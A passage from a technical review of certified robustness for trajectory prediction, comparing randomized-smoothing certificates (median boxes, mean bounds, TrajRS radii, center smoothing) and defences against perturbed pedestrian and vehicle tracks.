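No certificate can limit the mean of an unbounded function from percentiles alone. Imagine a predictor that outputs 0 m unless the noise pushes the input more than 4σ in one particular direction, in which case it outputs 1,000 m. This happens for about 0.003% of noisy copies, so the mean is 3 cm. At σ = 0.08 m, a perturbation of 0.1 m in that direction raises the share to 0.3% and the mean to 3 m. Replacing 1,000 m by a larger number makes the shift as large as one likes. A hundred noisy copies would usually give no warning, since 99.7% of the time none of them would show the extreme output. The median is 0 m before and after. (Own calculations.)

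If the outputs always lie between two known numbers l and u, the lemma does apply to the mean. Rescale the output to (f − l)/(u − l), which lies between 0 and 1. Then draw a random number V uniformly from the same range and consider the event "V is below the rescaled output". For a given output, the probability of this event equals the rescaled output, so its overall probability is the rescaled mean. *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning* (2019) uses a device of this kind. Since the lemma also covers events that involve extra randomness, a smoothed mean of m can move only within

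l + (u − l) · Φ(Φ⁻¹((m − l)/(u − l)) ± R/σ).

Trajectory predictors have no built-in bounds l and u. Bahari and colleagues therefore run the predictor on all training inputs and record the smallest and largest value of each output coordinate. A new input could still produce a value outside this range, so they clamp every output to the range before averaging. This makes the bound valid, because the certified function is now the clamped predictor. However, clamping would cut short a correct forecast for someone who runs faster than anyone in the training data.

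The resulting boxes are wide. Suppose the clamp allows −10 to 10 m and the smoothed mean is 0. At σ = 0.08 m the limits are ±7.9 m, even if all the noisy outputs lie within a few centimetres of zero. The formula uses only the mean and the range, so its limits must also hold if half of the outputs lie at −10 and half at 10. If the outputs follow a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.5 m, the median's limits are ±0.63 m. The mean's box also depends on where the prediction lies. A mean of 9 m would get limits of 3.1 and 10.0 m, less than half the width of the box at zero. These figures are this report's own calculations. Chiang and colleagues point out the same dependence in images, where the bound is tighter for objects near the edge than for those in the middle.

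Bahari and colleagues compared the mean and median rules on all their predictors and found that the median gave considerably smaller boxes. They suggest that this is because input noise makes the outputs diverse and outliers affect the mean more. The formula itself is probably a more direct cause, since it would give the mean a wide box even without outliers.

The mean can be a useful defence even when its certificate is weak. Schumann and colleagues averaged the predictions from 20 noisy copies of the input, without a certificate. On recordings from German roundabouts, attacks limited to 0.25 m raised the ADE of Trajectron++ from 0.12 m to 4.99 m. Averaging with position noise of σ = 0.25 m reduced the error under attack to 1.41 m, but raised the error without an attack to 0.34 m.

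The bound on the mean would be much tighter if the variance of the outputs were known. *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* (Zhang and Frank, 2026) proves that the mean moves by at most √C · √(exp(R²/σ²) − 1) if the noisy outputs have variance C. This follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, because the shift in the mean is the average product of the output's deviation from its mean and the density ratio's deviation from 1. The second square root is the standard deviation of that ratio. At R/σ = 1.25, the bound is 1.94 standard deviations of the output, or 0.97 m in the example where the standard deviation is 0.5 m (own calculation).

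Zhang and Frank tighten this further with the gradient of the smoothed predictor, whose length is G:

maximum shift = R·G + √(C − σ²G²) · √(exp(R²/σ²) − 1 − R²/σ²).

For a linear predictor, C equals σ²G², so the second term vanishes and the bound is exact, at 1.77 m for the rule that repeats the last step. In the paper's test, which predicted the rotation angle of handwritten digits, the gradient made the certificates significantly tighter. The method seems promising for trajectories, but it still needs some limit on the outputs. Samples cannot bound the variance of a function with unbounded outputs, because they can miss rare extremes, as they did in the 1,000 m example (own argument).

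### Measuring a box

Bahari and colleagues introduce three measures. The final bound half-diameter (FBD) is half the diagonal of the box at the last time step:

FBD = ½ · √((U_x − L_x)² + (U_y − L_y)²).

Certified-FDE is the distance from the true endpoint to the farthest point of that box, so it is an upper limit on the FDE under any allowed perturbation. The certified collision rate (Certified-Col) is the share of cases where at least one neighbour's true position falls inside the boxes. The ordinary collision rate instead counts cases where the predicted path collides with a neighbour's true path. Versions of FBD and Certified-FDE averaged over all steps led to similar conclusions.

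In the earlier example, suppose the sideways limits are −0.4 and 0.9 m around a median of 0.2 m, and the forward limits are 5.2 and 6.8 m around a median of 6.0 m. The FBD is √(0.65² + 0.8²) ≈ 1.03 m. If the pedestrian actually ended 0.5 m to the side and 6.5 m ahead, the FDE is 0.58 m. The corner of the box farthest from that endpoint is at −0.4 m sideways and 5.2 m forward, so the Certified-FDE is 1.58 m (all three results are own calculations). Unlike FBD, Certified-FDE combines the ordinary error with the size of the box. FBD can slightly understate how far the prediction might move, because the median need not lie in the middle of the box.

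More often FBD overstates it. The perturbation has one joint budget, and an attacker who spends all of it on moving the endpoint sideways has nothing left for moving it forward. For the rule that repeats the last step, the endpoints that an attacker can reach form a disc with a radius of 1.77 m. The box around this disc has a half-diagonal of 2.50 m, so FBD and Certified-FDE count corners that no perturbation can reach. The same rule of treating each coordinate separately ignores the links between time steps: a path that zigzags from one corner to the next lies inside the boxes, although the predictor would never produce it. (Own analysis.)

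### Taking the noise out again

Predictors learn from fairly smooth tracks, so the jitter that independent noise adds makes them less accurate. The denoiser in step 2 is meant to limit this loss of accuracy. The lemma holds for any function of the noisy input, so the certificate covers the denoiser and the predictor together, and neither needs retraining.

Bahari and colleagues use a small network with four one-dimensional convolution layers and two linear layers to denoise observed tracks. In training, they add Gaussian noise to clean tracks over t steps, following a fixed schedule, and the network learns to predict the total noise added. At test time, the method starts at the schedule step that corresponds to the chosen σ and subtracts the predicted noise step by step until it reaches a clean track. Unlike the diffusion predictor MID, which generates futures from pure noise, this network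 only cleans up the observed past.

Compared with three standard filters, the diffusion denoiser left the least noise. Each row shows how much remained of the noise in the input:

| Noise in the input | Left by a fourth-order polynomial fit | By a moving average | By the Wiener filter | By the diffusion denoiser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.14 |
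| 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.24 |

The denoiser's effect on the boxes is much larger than these differences. Bahari and colleagues compared EqMotion with and without the denoiser at equal accuracy. The denoiser reduced the FBD from 1.20 to 0.78 m at an FDE of 1.2 m, from 0.96 to 0.65 m at 1.3 m, and from 0.80 to 0.57 m at 1.4 m.

There are two reasons to expect such a gain (own argument). First, the denoiser preserves accuracy at higher noise levels, so one can choose a larger σ and read the limits from percentiles closer to the median. Second, it acts on the attacker's perturbation, because a filter that evens out neighbouring positions shrinks the difference between the last two. That difference makes the rule that repeats the last step so sensitive.

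It is less clear whether diffusion itself matters. In the 2024 version of their paper, Bahari and colleagues used the Wiener filter and reported the same three FBD values with denoising (0.78, 0.65 and 0.57 m). These figures support the use of a denoiser, but they do not show that the diffusion model gives smaller boxes than a classical filter. Denoising was also essential in object detection, where it raised the certified average precision (a standard accuracy score for detectors) of Chiang and colleagues' best configuration from 0.44% to 4.18%.

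To avoid implausible jitter, Schumann and colleagues instead tried adding the noise to a vehicle's control inputs, such as its acceleration, and computing the positions from those. For the predictor ADAPT in simulated left turns, with σ = 1 m and no attack, position noise raised the ADE from 1.17 to 6.58 m, while control noise of comparable size raised it only to 1.39 m. For Trajectron++, control noise gave the higher ADE, at 1.24 m compared with 0.68 m for position noise. The lemma would also apply to control noise, but the certificate would then cover a ball of changes to the controls, and so only tracks that the vehicle could drive (own argument). Such a certificate may be better suited to an attacking driver than to a tracking error.

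The denoiser can also help a robot without any certificate. Bahari and colleagues trained a policy to navigate a simulated crowd using predicted movements. Input noise of size 0.2 raised the policy's collision rate from 13.1% to 21.0%, and adding the denoiser lowered it to 15.1%.

### Results for predictors with one output

The main experiments use TrajNet++, with n = 100 noisy copies, R = 0.1 m and σ from 0.08 to 0.4 m. Besides AutoBot and EqMotion, Bahari and colleagues tested D-Pool, a neural network that pools the relative positions and velocities of neighbours, and Social-Force, which predicts movement from hand-written rules, including rules for avoiding collisions. In these experiments, each of the four models outputs a single trajectory, and the smoothed versions use the median.

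| Predictor | FDE, original (m) | FDE, smoothed (m) | Certified-FDE (m) | Collisions, smoothed | Certified-Col |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social-Force | 1.25 | 1.26 | 2.27 | 8.0% | 46% |
| D-Pool | 1.14 | 1.23 | 2.00 | 9.0% | 49% |
| AutoBot | 1.14 | 1.17 | 2.05 | 9.3% | 53% |
| EqMotion | 1.12 | 1.14 | 2.07 | 10.6% | 57% |

Smoothing reduces accuracy only slightly, raising the FDE by 1% to 6% at the smallest σ, depending on the predictor. The guaranteed error is 63% to 82% above the smoothed predictor's ordinary error (own calculation). For EqMotion at an FDE of 1.13 m, the FBD is 0.99 m, so a perturbation of 0.1 m leads to a box about ten times that size. For comparison, the linear rule that repeats the last step has a box with a half-diagonal of 2.50 m, and the linear rule that uses the average pace has one of 0.41 m (own calculations). Boxes grow with each time step because the outputs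 vary more further ahead.

Bahari and colleagues conclude that the most accurate model is not necessarily the most robust, because EqMotion has the lowest FDE and D-Pool the lowest Certified-FDE. The evidence for ranking these two is thin. Smoothing raised D-Pool's FDE by about 8%, more than any predictor's increase at the smallest noise level σ, so D-Pool's row probably reflects a higher σ. Raising σ generally shrinks the box and increases the ordinary error, so part of the 0.07 m difference in Certified-FDE may come from the choice of σ. The two versions of the paper also differ on how the predictors compare at equal accuracy. The 2024 text gives FBDs of 0.76 m for AutoBot, 0.77 m for EqMotion and 1.1 m for D-Pool at an FDE of 1.21 m, while the 2025 text describes D-Pool's boxes as the smallest for FDEs below 1.25 m. The result for Social-Force, which has both the largest boxes and the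 largest ordinary error, is firmer.

These figures cover errors in only one person's track. When the noise and the perturbation apply to everyone in the scene, EqMotion's FBD rises from 0.99 to 1.21 m at the same FDE of 1.13 m. If R stays at 0.1 m, everyone in the scene shares that perturbation budget, so the 22% increase is less modest than it seems for so many more inputs (own argument).

Certified collision rates of 46% to 57% mean that in about half of the cases some neighbour walks through the region that the predictor might output under perturbation. These neighbours need not have collided with anyone in reality, so the rate is not a probability of collision. A square box with an FBD of 0.99 m has sides of 1.4 m and covers about 2 square metres, so a companion walking 0.6 m to the side of the predicted path would be inside it. With one person per ten square metres, placed at random,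 such a box would contain somebody 18% of the time (the box dimensions and this percentage are my own calculations). Each prediction has twelve boxes, though the earlier ones are smaller, and the recordings come from crowded places, so rates this high are unsurprising.

Certified-Col depends on more than box size. Social-Force has the largest boxes but the lowest Certified-Col, probably because its avoidance rules place the predicted path, and therefore the box, further from other people. The rates are still a problem for a planner, because a robot that kept out of every box would give up a lot of free space in a crowd, some of it in box corners that no perturbed prediction can reach.

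On a subset of TrajNet++, Bahari and colleagues attacked the original EqMotion by projected gradient descent with perturbations of up to 0.1 m. The attack raised the FDE from 1.12 to 1.73 m, while the smoothed version had a Certified-FDE of 1.87 m on the same subset. The error guaranteed by smoothing is therefore close to the error that a known attack causes in the unprotected model. The certificate may still be more than 0.14 m above the true worst case, because the two numbers belong to different predictors. The worst case for the smoothed EqMotion lies somewhere between its ordinary error and 1.87 m, and only a strong attack on the smoothed version could narrow down how much of the box an attacker could use.

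Bahari and colleagues attacked the smoothed predictor in individual scenes, and its outputs stayed inside the boxes, as the theory requires. In object detection, the gap between the certified guarantee and the effect of an actual attack appears to be large. Chiang and colleagues' smoothed detector had a certified average precision about an eighth of its ordinary one, but an attack lowered its recall by only 1.1%. They concluded that their bound was probably quite loose.

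### A trimmed mean with a probability attached

The trimmed mean drops a fraction α of the values at each end and averages the rest, so it equals the mean at α = 0 and approaches the median as α approaches one half. Miri Rekavandi, Farokhi and colleagues (2024) derive a different kind of guarantee for it in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized α-Smoothing for Regression Models*. The user chooses an accepted range for each output coordinate, for instance within 1 m of a reference value, and the certificate gives a minimum probability that the trimmed mean lies in this range under any perturbation up to a given size.

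The lemma uses the share of noisy outputs inside the range to give a lower bound q on that share under perturbation. The method then draws n noisy outputs and trims the αn smallest and the αn largest (rounded to a whole number). If at most αn outputs lie outside the range, trimming removes them all, even if they are all on the same side. The remaining values then lie inside the range, and so does their average. The probability that the average lies inside the range is therefore at least the probability that a binomial variable with n trials and success rate 1 − q is at most αn.

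Suppose that 96.3% of the noisy outputs fall within the range at σ = 0.2 m. Then at least 90% still do under any perturbation of 0.1 m. With n = 50, Miri Rekavandi and colleagues calculate that q = 90% rises to 94% for α = 0.15 and 99% for α = 0.2. Without trimming, a single extreme output could push the average out of the range, so all 50 would have to fall within it, which has a probability of 0.5% (own calculation).

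The median box describes an ideal predictor that uses infinitely many noisy copies, whereas this guarantee covers the trimmed mean of the 50 copies that a car would compute. But the guarantee holds only with a stated probability, and for each coordinate separately. If that probability is 99% for each of 24 coordinates, the probability that all of them lie within their ranges could be as low as 76% (own calculation). Zhang and Frank also object that the accepted range surrounds the base predictor's output, although the car uses the smoothed one. They argue that moving the range to the smoothed prediction would invalidate the proof. A median box avoids this problem because its limits always enclose the smoothed prediction.

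Miri Rekavandi and colleagues tested the method on locating a camera from its images, with accepted errors of 1 or 5 m. The trimmed mean had a lower certified median error than the base model at every perturbation size, though the certificates used a confidence level of only 75%. Some images had negative radii, which means the required probability was not met even without a perturbation. Schumann and colleagues name trajectory prediction as a next step but leave open whether the guaranteed ranges would be tight enough to be useful there.

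## A certified radius for staying within a safety threshold

An output box limits where a prediction can go, but someone still has to decide whether every point in the box would be acceptable. *TrajRS*, which Zhang, Jin and colleagues published in June 2026, instead starts with a safety threshold s chosen by the user and computes how large a perturbation can be before the predictions might stray more than s from the true future. It reduces each noisy run of the predictor to a yes-or-no answer about whether the predictions were safe. The smoothing lemma applies directly to that answer, regardless of how many hypotheses and coordinates the predictor outputs.

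### From safe runs to a radius

The certification has six steps:

1. Make n copies of the observed scene and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every coordinate, including those of the neighbours.
2. Run the predictor on each copy to get K hypotheses.
3. Compute the ADE or FDE between each hypothesis and the true future.
4. Decide whether the copy counts as safe. For best-prediction robustness, at least one hypothesis must lie within s of the truth. For all-predictions robustness, all K must.
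5. From the number of safe copies, compute a lower confidence limit p on the probability that a noisy copy is safe.
6. If p is above one half, certify the radius R = σΦ⁻¹(p). Otherwise abstain.

The formula in step 6 comes from solving the smoothing lemma for the perturbation size at which the guaranteed probability of a safe copy falls to one half. Cohen and colleagues derived the same radius for a two-class image classifier, and here the classes are "safe" and "unsafe". For a sampler such as MID, p also depends on the predictor's own randomness.

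As an example, take σ = 0.3 m, s = 1 m and 10,000 noisy copies of one scene, and suppose that 9,000 of them are safe in the best-prediction sense. The observed share is 90%, but the true probability could be slightly lower. A confidence limit with a 0.1% chance of error gives p ≈ 0.890. Since Φ⁻¹(0.890) ≈ 1.23, the certified radius is 0.3 × 1.23 ≈ 0.37 m. (Own calculations, as are all later figures for this example.)

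The all-predictions version uses the same runs but a stricter count, so the method would abstain at the street corner, where there are hypotheses on both sides.

The choice of distance also matters, because an ADE below 1 m limits only the average error over the 12 predicted steps. A trajectory could in principle have no error for eleven steps and be nearly 12 m off at the last. If the error instead grows steadily with time, which is more typical, an ADE of 1 m means a final error of about 1.85 m (own calculations).

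Zhang and Frank object that inside-or-outside certificates like this one discard information about how the function behaves. A prediction 0.99 m from the truth counts the same as a perfect one. Part of this information is easy to recover from the distances in step 3. For a required radius R, the smallest threshold that could be certified is the Φ(R/σ) quantile of the errors over the noisy runs. With σ = 0.3 m, that is the 63rd percentile for R = 0.1 m and the 84th for R = 0.3 m, before allowing for sampling error. Median smoothing would use the same percentiles. *TrajRS* in effect applies median smoothing to a single number, the error, and guarantees that its median over the noisy runs stays below s (own derivation).

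One half is also a low bar for safety. Rekavandi, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2024), in *RS-Reg*, proved a version in which the user chooses the probability P with which a noisy run must remain acceptable. The radius is then

R = σ(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(P)).

Setting P = 1/2 makes the second term zero and gives the *TrajRS* radius, which is 0.37 m in the example. The radius falls to 0.17 m if 75% of the noisy runs must stay safe, and to 0.06 m if 85% must. A perturbation just under 0.37 m could therefore leave almost half of the runs unsafe, and the certificate would still hold.

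### The trajectory that comes out

A planner needs trajectories rather than a yes or a no. *TrajRS* selects the trajectories it returns using K-medoids, a clustering method that represents each group of noisy outputs by its medoid, the member with the smallest total distance to the rest of the group. Unlike a mean, a medoid is always a path that the predictor produced, so it cannot be an artificial path between two crossings.

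The theorem does not cover the medoid, however. Within the certified radius, more than half of the noisy runs are safe, but the medoid could still come from the unsafe minority. In an invented example with a single-output predictor and s = 1 m, the pedestrian really ends at the origin. Of 100 noisy copies, 54 end exactly a metre away, in three equal groups:

| Endpoint (m) | Number of copies | Total distance to all 100 endpoints (m) |
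|---|---|---|
| (−1, 0) | 18 | 292 |
| (0.5, 0.87) | 18 | 228 |
| (0.5, −0.87) | 18 | 228 |
| (4, 0) | 46 | 220 |

The smoothed answer is "safe", since 54 of the 100 copies are within a metre. But if K-medoids treats all the copies as one group, it returns the endpoint 4 m from the truth. The unsafe copies agree with each other perfectly, while the safe ones are spread around the truth, and that is enough to outweigh their majority. (Own calculations.)

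If a share q of the copies is safe, the triangle inequality implies that the medoid of a single group is at most s(2q + 1)/(2q − 1) from the truth (own derivation). This bound is 3.6s for q = 0.89 and grows without limit as q falls toward one half. The medoid will usually be much closer to the truth than the bound, because the safe copies tend to lie close together. With only one output coordinate, the medoid is a median, so it lies within s of the truth whenever more than half of the copies do.

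The output boxes of Bahari and colleagues don't have this gap, because they enclose the coordinate-wise median that the smoothed predictor returns. They therefore limit the error of the median prediction rather than the median of the errors.

### A different centre closes the gap

A small change to the rule for choosing the output would provide a guarantee. *Center Smoothing* (Kumar and Goldstein, 2021) returns the centre of the smallest ball that contains at least half of the noisy outputs. The paper uses this rule to bound how far the output moves under perturbation, but the same argument can bound the output's distance from the truth.

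Suppose that more than half of the predictions lie within s of the true future Y*. Let c be the centre of the smallest ball that holds more than half of them, and let r be its radius. The ball of radius s around Y* also holds more than half, so r cannot exceed s. Two groups that each contain more than half of the predictions must have at least one prediction Y in common. The triangle inequality then gives

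D(c, Y*) ≤ D(c, Y) + D(Y, Y*) ≤ r + s ≤ 2s.

The proof works for both ADE and FDE. FDE is not strictly a metric, because two different paths with the same endpoint have an FDE of zero, but Kumar and Goldstein point out that their argument does not need the distance between different paths to be nonzero.

Finding the smallest ball exactly can be hard, so Kumar and Goldstein choose the sampled output with the smallest median distance to the others. This at most doubles the radius of the ball, so the bound becomes 3s. K-medoids is very similar but uses the total distance; using the median instead makes the choice robust to a distant minority. In the example with 100 copies, this method would return one of the endpoints a metre from the truth, while the exact centre would be the truth itself.

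The table continues the example with σ = 0.3 m, s = 1 m and p = 0.89, now for a predictor with one output. It shows the largest error each rule could have, given the share of safe runs the lemma guarantees (own calculations).

| Size of the perturbation (m) | Safe runs, at least | Centre of the smallest ball (m) | Smallest median distance (m) | Medoid of one group (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89% | 2 | 3 | 3.6 |
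| 0.1 | 81% | 2 | 3 | 4.2 |
| 0.2 | 71% | 2 | 3 | 5.7 |
| 0.3 | 59% | 2 | 3 | 12 |
| 0.35 | 52% | 2 | 3 | 43 |

To keep the returned path within 1 m of the truth, one would have to certify with s = 0.5 m for the exact centre or 0.33 m for the approximation. Fewer runs would pass, so the certified radius would shrink.

The radius also depends on how many copies the car runs while driving. If it runs only 100 and the true share of safe copies is 52%, most of the 100 could easily be unsafe. With a true share of about 63%, there is a 99.5% chance that more than half will be safe. Setting P = 0.63 in the formula from *RS-Reg* reduces the radius from 0.37 to 0.27 m (own calculation). Cohen and colleagues describe a related weakness in classifiers, in which an attacker who lowers the top class's probability to just over one half can often force the smoothed classifier to abstain.

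Averaging the noisy outputs would be a much weaker fix. Rekavandi and colleagues give a certificate for the average of a predictor with bounded outputs. The user accepts a wider range for the average than for the individual runs. Suppose safe runs end at most 1 m to the side of the truth, unsafe runs can end up to 10 m away, and the average may be off by 2 m. In the worst case, all safe runs end at 1 m and all unsafe runs at 10 m, so the average stays within 2 m only if at most one run in nine is unsafe. With p = 0.89, this allows almost no perturbation, whereas the centre of the smallest ball keeps its 2 m bound for perturbations of up to 0.37 m (own calculations, for very many noisy copies).

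### Where the repair stops working

The 2s bound requires more than half of the *predictions* to lie near the truth. The certificate guarantees this for a single-output predictor. The all-predictions version also guarantees it, because every hypothesis in a safe run is within s of the truth. If we take any one hypothesis from each run, such as the k-th, their centre will be within 2s of the truth.

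Best-prediction robustness does not guarantee that most of the pooled hypotheses are near the truth. With K = 20, a run is safe even if 19 of its hypotheses are far off, so when just over half of the runs are safe, only slightly more than one in forty of the pooled hypotheses has to be near the truth. At the street corner, suppose every noisy run gives one hypothesis on the left, where the pedestrian goes, and three on the right. Every run is safe in the best-prediction sense, but the smallest ball that contains most of the hypotheses lies on the right, about 6 m from the truth. Keeping only the closest hypothesis from each run would restore the majority, but selecting it requires knowing the true future.

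If the outputs are numbered, this problem can be avoided by certifying a single hypothesis (own argument). A first batch of noisy runs identifies the hypothesis that is most often within s of the truth, say number 7. Fresh runs are then used to estimate how often hypothesis 7 is within s, and that event is certified instead. Cohen and colleagues split their samples in the same way, using 100 to guess the class and 100,000 to estimate its probability. If the smoothed predictor returns a separate centre for each of the K numbers, centre 7 will lie within 2s of the truth throughout the certified radius. The returned set therefore has best-prediction robustness with threshold 2s, and the planner does not have to identify number 7 as the good hypothesis. However, p is smaller, because runs in which another hypothesis takes over the correct behaviour no longer count. An index swap can reduce p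 to below one half. The method does not suit Trajectron++ and MID, which draw their hypotheses at random and so have no stable numbering.

*Clustered Randomized Smoothing for Stochastic Prediction Functions* (Figueiredo, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2026) certifies an output chosen by clustering. The method divides the space of possible outputs into regions, one for each behaviour, and takes a trimmed mean of the noisy outputs in each region. It then returns one of these means at random, each with a probability that matches its region's share of the noisy outputs. The paper's theorem gives a minimum probability that the returned prediction lies in one of several boxes. A first batch of samples determines the regions and boxes, and fresh samples then estimate the probabilities.

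Figueiredo and colleagues note that the guarantee depends on keeping the same regions for every input within the radius. This is awkward in practice because a car receives only the perturbed track and would naturally cluster the outputs around that, which may produce different regions from those around the clean track. A certificate for the *TrajRS* medoids would have the same problem, because K-medoids also regroups the outputs for each input (own argument).

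### One budget for the whole scene

The definitions in *TrajRS* let each agent's track move by up to r, whereas the certified radius R limits the joint size of all the changes. If a pedestrian has N neighbours, the certificate therefore satisfies the definition only for

r = R/√(N + 1).

The next table applies this to R = 0.37 m, with eight observed positions per person (own calculations).

| People in the scene | Each track may move by (m) | If all eight positions shift equally, each by (m) |
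|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 0.18 | 0.065 |
| 9 | 0.12 | 0.043 |
| 25 | 0.074 | 0.026 |

With nine people, the certificate barely covers the perturbations of up to 0.03 m per coordinate that *TrajPAC* uses, even if they apply to everybody. Together, these perturbations have a size of at most 0.03 × √144 = 0.36 m. With 25 people, the certificate would no longer cover them.

If only one person's track is wrong, for instance because that pedestrian is an attacker, the full radius applies to that person. The division by √(N + 1) matters for errors that affect everyone at once, such as camera shake. This division is unavoidable if only p is known, because the lemma's worst case is a half-space. If the half-space's boundary responds equally to all N + 1 tracks, moving each track by slightly more than R/√(N + 1) is enough to bring the safe share below one half (own argument).

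Different noise levels for different people could soften the loss. If the target's track gets noise σ and each neighbour's gets τ, the lemma holds with ‖δ‖/σ replaced by the square root of the sum of each track's squared shift divided by its own noise variance. When everyone moves by r, this gives

r = Φ⁻¹(p)/√(1/σ² + N/τ²).

With eight neighbours, σ = 0.3 m and τ = 0.6 m, the radius per person rises from 0.12 to 0.21 m if p stays at 0.89. That is plausible only where the prediction depends little on the neighbours, since otherwise the extra noise would lower p. (Own derivation and calculations.)

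### What the experiments measured

Zhang, Jin and colleagues tested Trajectron++, MID, AgentFormer and MemoNet. AgentFormer is a transformer network that handles time and social interactions together, and MemoNet looks up similar cases in a memory built from the training data. For best-prediction robustness, they used 500 samples from ETH/UCY and from the Stanford Drone Dataset, which contains overhead recordings of a university campus, with n = 10,000 noisy copies and K = 20 hypotheses. For all-predictions robustness, they used selected individual trajectories from the same datasets, with n = 1,000.

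More noise made the predictions less accurate. On ETH/UCY, MemoNet's ADE nearly tripled across the noise levels, from 0.21 to 0.59 m. The *TrajRS* paper concludes that smoothing does not severely reduce accuracy, which is hard to accept for MemoNet. The error may grow because MemoNet retrieves the wrong memories when a track is noisy, though the experiments do not isolate this effect.

The separate tests by Schumann and colleagues also show that the accuracy lost through smoothing varies a good deal between models and datasets. Their smoothed predictors average the noisy outputs instead of choosing a medoid. The figures below are for position noise of σ = 0.25 m, without an attack.

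| Predictor and dataset | ADE, original (m) | ADE, smoothed (m) |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectron++, simulated left turns | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| ADAPT, simulated left turns | 1.17 | 1.42 |
| Trajectron++, German roundabouts | 0.12 | 0.34 |
| ADAPT, German roundabouts | 0.54 | 1.50 |

Training the predictor on noisy tracks can reduce the loss, though not reliably. On the roundabouts with σ = 1 m, it lowered ADAPT's smoothed error from 3.54 to 1.67 m but raised that of Trajectron++ from 0.61 to 0.82 m.

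The main robustness result in *TrajRS* is the certified safety rate, the share of test samples whose certified radius is at least a given size. Zhang and colleagues plotted this rate against radius for each noise level. A higher σ extended the curves to larger radii but slightly lowered the rate at small radii. This trade-off follows from the formula. In the worked example, p = 0.89 at σ = 0.3 m gives a radius of 0.37 m, and doubling σ would give a larger radius as long as p stayed above 0.73 (own calculation). But where p is only slightly above 0.5, a higher σ may push it below 0.5, and those scenes would lose their certificate. Using more copies mainly raised the largest certifiable radius, which is about 3.2σ for n = 10,000. Changing s did not alter the general pattern, and the confidence level had little effect.

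With 500 samples, a measured rate has a standard error of up to 2.2 percentage points (own calculation), so small differences between models may be sampling error. The effect of σ is more reliable because it appeared for every model.

The paper compares these curves with the results of attacks on the unsmoothed base models and concludes that smoothing makes them more robust. The reasoning is sound, and Cohen and colleagues used it earlier for images. The attack gives an upper limit on how often the base model is safe, and the certificate gives a lower limit for the smoothed model. Where the lower limit is above the upper limit, the smoothed model is more robust, and no other attack can change that.

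For classifiers, the certified answer is the class that the smoothed classifier returns. In *TrajRS*, the certified rate concerns whether at least half of the noisy runs are safe, while the attacks test trajectories that the base model outputs. A higher certified rate therefore does not prove that the returned medoids are safer than the original predictions. The ADE figures do describe returned trajectories, but only for unperturbed inputs. Attacking the smoothed predictor and measuring the error of its medoids would test the returned trajectories under perturbation, and replacing the medoid with the centre of the smallest ball would give a proof for the all-predictions version, at twice the threshold (own argument).

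## Smoothing a whole set of trajectories

The certified radius that Zhang and colleagues compute in *TrajRS* does not depend on the order in which a run lists its hypotheses. Methods that return K smoothed trajectories do depend on this order, because they must match hypotheses across noisy runs. The k-th output box combines the k-th hypotheses of all runs, which makes sense only if the k-th output keeps describing the same behaviour when noise changes the input. Bahari and colleagues assume that it does because "each mode captures a specific behavior", but their published algorithm has no step that checks or restores the order.

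### What an index swap does to the mean and the box

Suppose that a predictor has two outputs. Output 1 usually ends 2 m to the right (+2) and output 2 usually ends 2 m to the left (−2), each with a standard deviation of 0.5 m between noisy runs. In a share ρ of the runs the two outputs trade places, which leaves the set of predictions as it was. The mean of output 1 is then

2(1 − ρ) − 2ρ = 2 − 4ρ.

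The table shows what happens to output 1 when R = 0.1 m and σ = 0.08 m, so R/σ = 1.25 (own calculations).

| Share of runs with a swap, ρ | Mean (m) | Median (m) | Median's box (m) | Width of the box (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.4 to 2.6 | 1.3 |
| 5% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 1.2 to 2.6 | 1.4 |
| 10% | 1.6 | 1.9 | 0.8 to 2.6 | 1.8 |
| 12% | 1.5 | 1.9 | −1.4 to 2.6 | 4.0 |
| 25% | 1.0 | 1.8 | −2.1 to 2.5 | 4.6 |

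As ρ increases, the mean moves steadily towards the middle, a position that neither output predicts. The median hardly moves, but its lower limit is the 10.6th percentile. Once ρ passes 10.6%, that percentile falls in the left-hand group, and the box widens almost at once to about 4 m.

The wide box is correct for output 1. If 10.6% of the runs swap, then under the lemma a perturbation of 0.1 m could raise that share to one half, and beyond one half the median flips to the left. The box for output 2 is its mirror image. A planner therefore receives two boxes that each stretch across the street, although two small boxes would be enough to describe the set.

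As with the single output that switched between two streets, the box tolerates more swaps at a higher σ, but more noise probably also causes more swaps. To check this for a given predictor, one could collect the endpoints of each numbered output over the noisy runs and look for a second group.

A sampler is the extreme case, because its seventh draw in one run is independent of its seventh draw in the next. Suppose that half of all draws at the street corner end at −3 m and half at 3 m. The average of the seventh draws from 20 independent runs then ends near 0, with a standard deviation of 3/√20 ≈ 0.67 m. The same holds for each draw number, so all K smoothed trajectories end close together between the two streets (own calculation).

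### Averaging by number under attack

The defence that Schumann and colleagues tested on vehicles treats the predictor as a function that returns K sampled trajectories. It averages the outputs of N = 20 noisy runs element by element.

The experiments cover two predictors, Trajectron++ and ADAPT, and two datasets. In L-GAP, which comes from a driving simulator, the attacker turns left across the path of an oncoming car. In rounD, recorded at German roundabouts, the attacker tries to enter the roundabout in front of another car. The attack uses projected gradient descent on the attacker's control inputs to raise the ADE, moving the observed positions by at most 0.25, 0.5 or 1 m.

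The defence adds Gaussian noise to either the positions or the controls. Schumann and colleagues scaled the control noise so that the position error it accumulates over the observed track roughly matches σ. The table gives the ADE in metres at σ = 0.25 m for predictors that had not trained on noisy tracks.

| Predictor and dataset | Noise added | No attack | Attack up to 0.25 m | Attack up to 1 m |
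|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectron++, L-GAP | none | 0.473 | 0.663 | 2.057 |
| | position | 0.471 | 0.637 | 2.020 |
| | control | 0.637 | 0.749 | 2.563 |
| ADAPT, L-GAP | none | 1.169 | 1.867 | 2.952 |
| | position | 1.420 | 1.617 | 2.723 |
| | control | 1.164 | 1.509 | 1.428 |
| Trajectron++, rounD | none | 0.116 | 4.989 | 6.335 |
| | position | 0.341 | 1.405 | 2.708 |
| | control | 0.533 | 2.822 | 4.880 |
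| ADAPT, rounD | none | 0.537 | 0.655 | 0.747 |
| | position | 1.504 | 1.582 | 1.644 |
| | control | 0.494 | 0.541 | 0.569 |

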